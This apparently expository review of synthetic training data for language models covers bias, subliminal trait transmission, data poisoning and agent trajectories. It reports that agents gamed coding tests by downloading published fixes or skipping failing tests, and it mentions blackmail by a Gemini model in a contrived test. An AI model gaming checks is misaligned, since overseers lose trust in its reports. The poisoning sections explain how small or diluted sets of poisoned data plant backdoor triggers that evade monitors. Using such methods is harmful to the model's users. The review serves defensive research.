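Contextual calibration was the only method that helped much. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and then adjusts the judge's scores. The judges did little better than chance at recognizing their own student models, so they could not lower those models' scores to offset the bias.

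Human ratings offer a more independent check, and the sample needn't be large. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about five points, which is small enough to detect when a judge gives a 60 percent win rate to a student no better than its rival. But the raters need time and expertise. The crowd workers in the 2023 imitation research were also impressed by style, so a hurried human sample could confirm the judge's mistake.

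### Social, political and dialect bias

A filter can change whose writing a dataset contains without editing any text. Suppose a tenth of a set of equally useful pages are in a dialect and the rest are in standard English. If a quality filter keeps 40 percent of the dialect pages and 60 percent of the others, the dialect's share falls from 10 to 6.9 percent. A second filter that treats the finished pairs the same way would reduce it to 4.7 percent. A generator that rewrites the answers in standard English could then remove the remaining dialect, whereas excerpting would preserve the wording of any pages that passed the filters.

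Idahl and colleagues pointed out that filters favor some subjects, but that alone doesn't establish a bias against particular speakers or political views. To test for such bias, a developer could write the potato advice in two dialects, or find equally well-argued articles on opposite sides of an issue, and compare how often the filter keeps each one.

About a hundred pages of each kind would be enough to detect a 20-point gap. People who know the dialect should confirm that the pages are equally clear. A random sample would be inefficient, since 200 pages would include only about 20 in a dialect that makes up a tenth of the pages. Using annotating models from different developers could also help, because people could then read the pages on which the models disagree. This comparison would miss any bias that the models share.

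For generators, there is some experimental evidence on stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used BBQ, a test that asks questions such as who committed a crime when the text gives too little information to decide. The correct answer is "unknown". They calculated

bias score = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100,

where β measures how strongly the model's answers lean toward the stereotype. A model with 60 percent accuracy and a β of 0.5 scores 20. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, whatever associations it may have learned.

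Their main experiments used deliberately biased teachers, but the comparison runs are more relevant to ordinary datasets. Training Llama-3.1-8B on stories or code from an ordinary teacher lowered its average bias score by 3.4 to 7.9 points, and Cho and colleagues conclude that ordinary synthetic data tends to reduce bias. But in a separate control, stories from an ordinary teacher given no biased instruction raised the score by 0.9 points, which is close to no change. There is no sign in these results that an ordinary teacher makes stereotypes worse, but they don't firmly establish an improvement.

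This result is reassuring only within a narrow scope. To study hidden transmission, Cho and colleagues removed every example that referred to the group in question. Real instruction data contains many references to people, so a generator that writes every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man could pass on a stereotype through text that this experiment would have discarded. The BBQ scores also don't measure political slant or the treatment of dialects.

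### Traits hidden in harmless-looking text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the original design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favorite animal.

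The number lists in the contamination research carried benchmark knowledge in a similar way. A content filter can't stop this kind of transmission, because no single list contains anything objectionable. One explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also changes the probabilities of some digits. Training on those digits can then make "cat" more likely in the student.

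Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model, presumably because different models have different entanglements. It is therefore unlikely to be a problem for FinePhrase and FineInstructions, whose students started from their own random parameters. It is more relevant to methods like Self-Instruct and KITE, in which a model trains on the output of a copy of itself.

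Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction whose rank limits how complex it can be. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They found no transmission in Llama 3.1 at any rank they tried.

The bias also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. One Qwen student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about animals when tested with that prompt. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, compared with a baseline of 8.9 percent.

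Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but a later result suggests that this is too strong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also observed hidden transmission in Gemma 3 4B with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs it vanished as training continued. In their experiment, the training algorithm mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The fragility of the effect is only partly reassuring, because developers often use LoRA and a test with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

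Cho and colleagues tested whether text closer to real training data could carry a social bias. Each student trained on filtered stories or code from a biased teacher with the same base model. These are the increases in the bias score, averaged over the four stereotypes:

| Student | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

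Each figure comes from the point in training at which the bias was greatest, which makes the attack look somewhat more effective. After three passes through the stories, for example, the Llama students' average increase was 21.6 points. The effect was specific to the targeted group, though. When the teacher's bias concerned Muslims, the Llama student's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religions fell by 3.0.

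The bias also appeared in open-ended answers. GPT-4o judged about a fifth of the original Llama model's answers to be biased. After training, that proportion rose by between 26 and 62 percentage points, depending on the stereotype.

Mathematics data passed on almost none of the annotating model's bias, with no increase above 2.5 points. The model has few choices of wording in a worked solution, so this result is encouraging for datasets of problems with checkable answers.

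The effect also occurred only when the teacher's safety training no longer worked properly. An ordinary developer would not choose such a teacher but might get one from an unknown supplier. The effect was much weaker when the teacher came from another model family. Mistral's bias score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with data from Llama.

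Choosing a generator unrelated to the student is therefore sensible, for much the same reason as choosing an unrelated judge, but the Mistral result shows that it doesn't provide complete protection.

Cho and colleagues report that the biased students' general abilities hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. However, the changes may be larger than reported. The paper gives them in percentage points, but one of them, 0.03 points on GSM8K, is less than half a question. Unless the figures are averages over several students, they may be fractions, in which case the largest loss would be 12 points on ARC.

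A statistical check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It measures whether a dataset's text becomes more probable when a model first reads a statement of the suspected stereotype, and compares the change with the effect of 20 neutral statements. The check caught all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. The developer also has to guess which bias to look for.

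Evidence from a commercial model suggests that inherited behavior also occurs outside laboratory experiments. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had after supervised tuning but other models lacked. These included confusion about dates and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Filtering out examples of such behavior often worked surprisingly poorly.

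They traced two traits, blackmail and confusion about dates, mostly to the teacher that wrote the responses. They found small sets of prompts for which switching to a different teacher removed the behavior, while dropping the prompts did not. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider. Some examples may have contained mild versions of the trait that the filter missed.

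Provenance records that give the name and version of the model that wrote each pair, and of that model's base, let a developer check in advance whether the generator and student are related. If a trait appears later, the developer can find the responsible teacher's pairs and have another model answer the same prompts. The records can't reveal a trait by themselves, and they are accurate only if the supplier is honest. But without them, the only option may be to drop suspicious examples, which failed in the Gemini experiments.

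### Poisoned pages and teachers

Some bias may be deliberate. Anyone can publish a web page, and a developer may buy or download pairs from a supplier whose teacher model nobody has checked. Attackers can use such data to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

It may take only a small number of pages to poison a model. Clarke and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. That research used ordinary documents, so the number may not apply to instruction pairs made from them. A generator might drop or reword the harmful part of a page. Excerpting is otherwise the best way to limit a generator's influence, but it would be more likely to preserve the harmful part.

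Having people read a random sample of the data is a poor defense at this scale. If 250 poisoned pages yielded three pairs each in a dataset the size of FineInstructions, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would have about a 7 percent chance of containing any of them, and a reader who found one might see nothing wrong with it.

Adding clean data from other sources can weaken the effect of poisoned data, but it can also strengthen it. In earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal transmission. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary that Clarke and colleagues published in November 2026, describes cases where the opposite happens. They trained small models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone. When they added clean examples of the same kind, the models learned the backdoor.

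In the least harmful of these experiments, the hidden trait was answering in German. The student never answered in German after training on the poisoned examples alone. When clean examples were added, it did so for 72 percent of prompts containing the trigger and for none of the others. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed about as safe as the original model's.

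Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example has both the trigger and the trait, nothing in the data connects the trait with the trigger in particular. When the data also includes similar examples that have neither, the trigger distinguishes the two groups. This explanation fits their finding that removing the distinguishing feature from the German data eliminated the effect. Unrelated clean data generally had a weaker effect or none.

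Clarke and colleagues experimented on two small language models, mostly trained with LoRA, and a small image classifier, using poisoned data they had constructed. They didn't test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Even so, the results undermine the practice of testing each source separately and then combining those that pass. A developer also needs to test a student trained on the final mixture, with prompts that resemble each source. Screening the text itself can also miss problems. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), training data passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

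The contrast effect also complicates the case for mixed annotators. Using several teachers can dilute the habits of each, but if one teacher writes all the medical pairs and another all the legal ones, the subject could act as a trigger. Giving each teacher a share of every subject would make this less likely. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing or standardizing templates and tags that identify the source, though they haven't tested this. The backtranslation dataset used such tags to help its student keep two styles apart. Developers can still keep provenance records without creating this problem by storing them in a separate file that the student never trains on.

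## What developers report about models trained on such data

Several developers of full-size models have published how much model-written text they used in pretraining. NVIDIA gives figures in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Alibaba gives rougher ones in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Two smaller companies, Upstage in South Korea and Arcee in the United States, report theirs in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon*, from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives the most detailed account.

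### Amounts and stages

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic text | Stage | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | "trillions" | Throughout, with a larger share in the second stage | Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and code versions |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 trillion | 2.1 trillion newly rewritten web tokens, added to older sets | Throughout | Mainly Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic web text together: 49%, later 38% | Throughout | Qwen3 models for much of the new data |
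| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion | Up to 64% of the later phases | Solar Pro 2 and other open models |
| Arcee Trinity Large | Mixtures of up to 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion, 6.5 trillion of it rephrased web text | Pretraining | DatologyAI's system |
| K2-Horizon | 22 trillion for four of its six models | About 10 trillion | Pretraining | Mainly GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B |

These totals cover different kinds of text. Qwen3's synthetic text includes textbooks and code as well as questions with answers, and much of K2-Horizon's consists of worked solutions to mathematics problems that didn't come from ordinary web pages.

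Developers can also generate far more text than they use to train a model. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating pages from Nemotron-CC. But the Super model's training stage for these languages included only 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it written by people. The model's scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 points, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the translated and human text.

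NVIDIA originally rephrased only the best pages in its crawl. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it also rewrote pages from the next quality band, applying five prompts to text from 110 Common Crawl snapshots dated 2013 to 2025. This brought its rewritten English web text to roughly 4 trillion tokens, including about 1.95 trillion tokens of rewrites and question-answer pairs from the previous release. NVIDIA has published most of its new data, while Alibaba has published the Qwen3 models but not the text they trained on.

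Alibaba trains its models partly on data produced by earlier ones. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), it used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to extract and refine existing mathematical question-answer pairs and to write new ones. A mathematics model trained on that material then helped write the data for Qwen2.5-Math, which later wrote some of the data for Qwen3. This succession resembles the one in model-collapse theory, except that new human text is added along the way. The largest Qwen3 base model beat the largest open Qwen2.5 base model on every test in Alibaba's comparison, so there is no sign of general collapse, although such tests could easily miss a loss of rare content.

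To make their largest web-based set, K2-Horizon's developers started with about 6 million questions and retrieved eight documents for each. GPT-OSS-120B then used the documents to write texts such as legal memoranda, lesson plans and plans with fixed budgets. This produced 1.1 billion texts, or nearly 190 per question, with 3.18 trillion tokens in total. The developers also took web pages and appended questions that a program could answer exactly, such as how often the letter "g" occurs. These question-answer pairs need no generator model and can't contain invented facts, but they teach a narrow skill.

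Most of K2-Horizon's synthetic pretraining data is unverified. Its developers argue that a solution with a mistake still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that writing "2+2=5" gets only one token wrong. This argument is reasonable when the mistake comes late, but an early mistake can make many later steps wrong too. The argument also suits pretraining better than instruction tuning, where unchecked WebInstruct answers made strong base models worse.

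### What the developers tested

Wide adoption shows that developers consider the data worth paying for, but not how much it contributed to a finished model. Measuring that would require training a second model on trillions of tokens without the data. NVIDIA instead tested several new datasets by adding them late in the training of smaller or intermediate models.

| Synthetic data added | Test | Without | With |
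|---|---|---|---|
| Questions modeled on public training sets | MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| | GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| | Mathematics average | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Factual questions made from Wikipedia articles | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Legal datasets, partly synthetic | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |

The first set imitates the tasks and answer formats of existing benchmarks, so some of its effect may come from the benchmark-format alignment that Niklaus and colleagues describe. The Wikipedia result is better evidence about the effect of turning pages into questions. Wikipedia was already in the pretraining mixture, so the gain probably came at least partly from training on the same facts again as questions. However, the SimpleQA test had been changed to multiple choice, and some of the new training questions were also multiple choice.

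A more direct comparison found no advantage for question-answer pairs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model. To choose data for a late training stage, its developers compared real web pages from Nemotron-CC, synthetic question-answer pairs made from the same documents, and a mixture of both. Each run used 10 billion tokens and the same mathematics data. The average score rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with real pages, 0.441 with synthetic pairs and 0.439 with the mixture. The developers chose the real pages because these gave slightly better scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

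This result is compatible with the gains in the FinePhrase experiments, where small models were trained from scratch. A model near the end of pretraining has already been trained on many pages and may gain less from a more convenient presentation. Ten billion tokens may also be too few to show a difference.

Nemotron-CC did better in a longer comparison, cited in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), in which NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. But the datasets also differ in their pages and filters, so the gap can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

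One objection to the FineInstructions results is that the web-trained models had not received instruction tuning. A small experiment in *It's All Training* (2026), which introduces SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, addresses this objection. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web data gave no valid answers before post-training, and afterward it still trailed the SYNTH model by more than ten points. The SYNTH model's lead therefore did not come only from having seen the question format, at least at this very small size.

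K2-Horizon's experiments suggest that testing on small models may make instruction data look more valuable than it is. Its developers compared a mixture containing 36.8 percent web text and 4.1 percent instruction data to one containing 23.0 percent web text and 13.1 percent instruction data. All the mixtures also contained a great deal of other synthetic text.

| Mixture | Measured, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted, 31.2 billion parameters |
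|---|---|---|
| More web text | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| More instruction data | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The developers followed the prediction and chose more web text. The prediction extrapolates to a model about 20 times larger than any used to fit it, trained on about 340 times as many tokens. They didn't train a large model on the instruction-heavy mixture, so nobody knows whether the order reverses. If it does, developers who relied on many of the controlled experiments with small students would choose the wrong mixture.

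### Faults in trained models

A few reports describe harm, though developers have less reason to publish it than success. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from a new Chinese team. When someone asked an early version for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense, then answered that question. The team traced this to a large number of similar questions in a public question-answer corpus. In response to another prompt, the model produced an endless series of nearly identical division problems, which came from a synthetic-data pipeline with too little variety in its prompts.

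After the team changed the filters and prompts, the average score over 22 tests at one trillion training tokens rose from 47.78 in the first trial to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The training settings and the rest of the data also changed, so these figures don't measure the damage done by the repetitive pairs.

After it began training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that its quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages, including advertisements, among those it had translated into English from nine languages. Before publishing the data, it applied another filter, which removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens and slightly improved scores in an internal test. The published data is therefore cleaner than the data the model started training on.

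### A shared supply of data

Many developers reuse the same public datasets instead of generating their own. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens in the corpus for *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's Nemotron releases, which contain both ordinary and synthetic text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes updating the model's English web data with Nemotron-CC. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports five passes over one of NVIDIA's specialized synthetic collections, for a total of 1.35 trillion tokens.

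Models from five developers who all use Nemotron data don't amount to five independent tests of rewriting, and a mistake in one release can reach all of them. NVIDIA used the same small Qwen3 model to rewrite much of its newer web text, so patterns in that model's output can also spread to models trained on the text.

The Marin mixture from September 2026 is larger and draws on more sources. Held describes 152 open datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens before curation. Most of the tokens come from a few datasets by NVIDIA, Hugging Face, the research institute Ai2 and a European Union language project. Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens, much more than removing benchmark matches did.

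The total combines human and synthetic text, including recorded sessions of AI agents, so the synthetic share can't be worked out from it. If Marin's starting collection contained all of NVIDIA's roughly 4 trillion rewritten tokens, those alone would make up about 16 percent of it. Removing duplicates would probably leave most of these rewrites in, because their wording differs from the original pages. The final share also depends on how often Marin samples each group of documents.

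### From answers to recorded task attempts

A question-answer pair usually gives only a solution, sometimes with the reasoning behind it. A model that repairs software also needs to search files, run tests and recover from failed attempts. Developers therefore train models on trajectories, which record each action an agent takes and the result.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of synthetic training data. Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote several question-answer pairs for each selected Common Crawl page, with later questions requiring deeper understanding. The same model also worked through programming tasks in environments where it could run code, and its sessions became training data.

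*No Second Run* built trajectories from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. AI agents turned about 260,000 of them into 220,000 tasks, each with instructions, a working copy of the software and tests. The tests had to fail on the original code and pass on a reference solution. Models including DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS then attempted the tasks through nine agent programs. Of about 2 million attempts, 1.1 million passed the filters, giving more than 100 billion tokens.

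This extends the structure of an instruction pair. The pull request is the source document, the task is the prompt, the trajectory is the response, and the tests are an extra annotation. Running tests is a stronger check than asking a judge whether a page supports an answer, but some agents cheated by downloading the published fix or skipping the failing tests. The team therefore also had agents inspect the recorded actions.

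Trajectories made up 15 percent of the final stage of 200 billion tokens, or about 30 billion of the 11.8 trillion tokens in the whole run. Question-answer data made up a larger share, rising from 10 percent in the middle of training to 32 percent in the stage before the trajectories were added. After light tuning, the model had the highest average score on four agent tests among the models compared, but the team didn't train a version without the trajectories to measure their effect.

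NVIDIA ran a closer comparison for Nemotron 3.5 Super. It added 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering data, including trajectories, whole code repositories and change histories. After identical tuning, scores rose from 6.4 to 10.4 percent on one agent test and from 48.4 to 61.8 percent on another. The extra training also damaged the model's handling of very long inputs. NVIDIA needed another 9 billion tokens of training to raise the model's score on a million-token test from 33.5 to 81.0.

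### Licenses, distillation and closed models

Developers often use other companies' models to write and label their data. NVIDIA used Microsoft's Phi-4 to clean web pages containing code, and K2-Horizon's developers used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write tasks and record attempts at them. NVIDIA also found that some teacher models' answers promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed examples with phrases such as "our nation" and "our party", but this filter would miss the same views in less obvious wording.

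A generator's license terms can also apply to models trained on its output. *EngGPT2* (2026) warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on one Nemotron instruction dataset must comply with Qwen and DeepSeek license terms. K2-Horizon's developers removed the outputs of certain Qwen and Llama models from the public datasets they reused, probably because of licensing. Upstage used only open models to generate Solar Open's synthetic data, partly to comply with licenses.

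American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe the training data for their closed models only in broad categories. They don't publish the data or a breakdown by source and generator, so outsiders can't tell how many web-derived pairs those models trained on.
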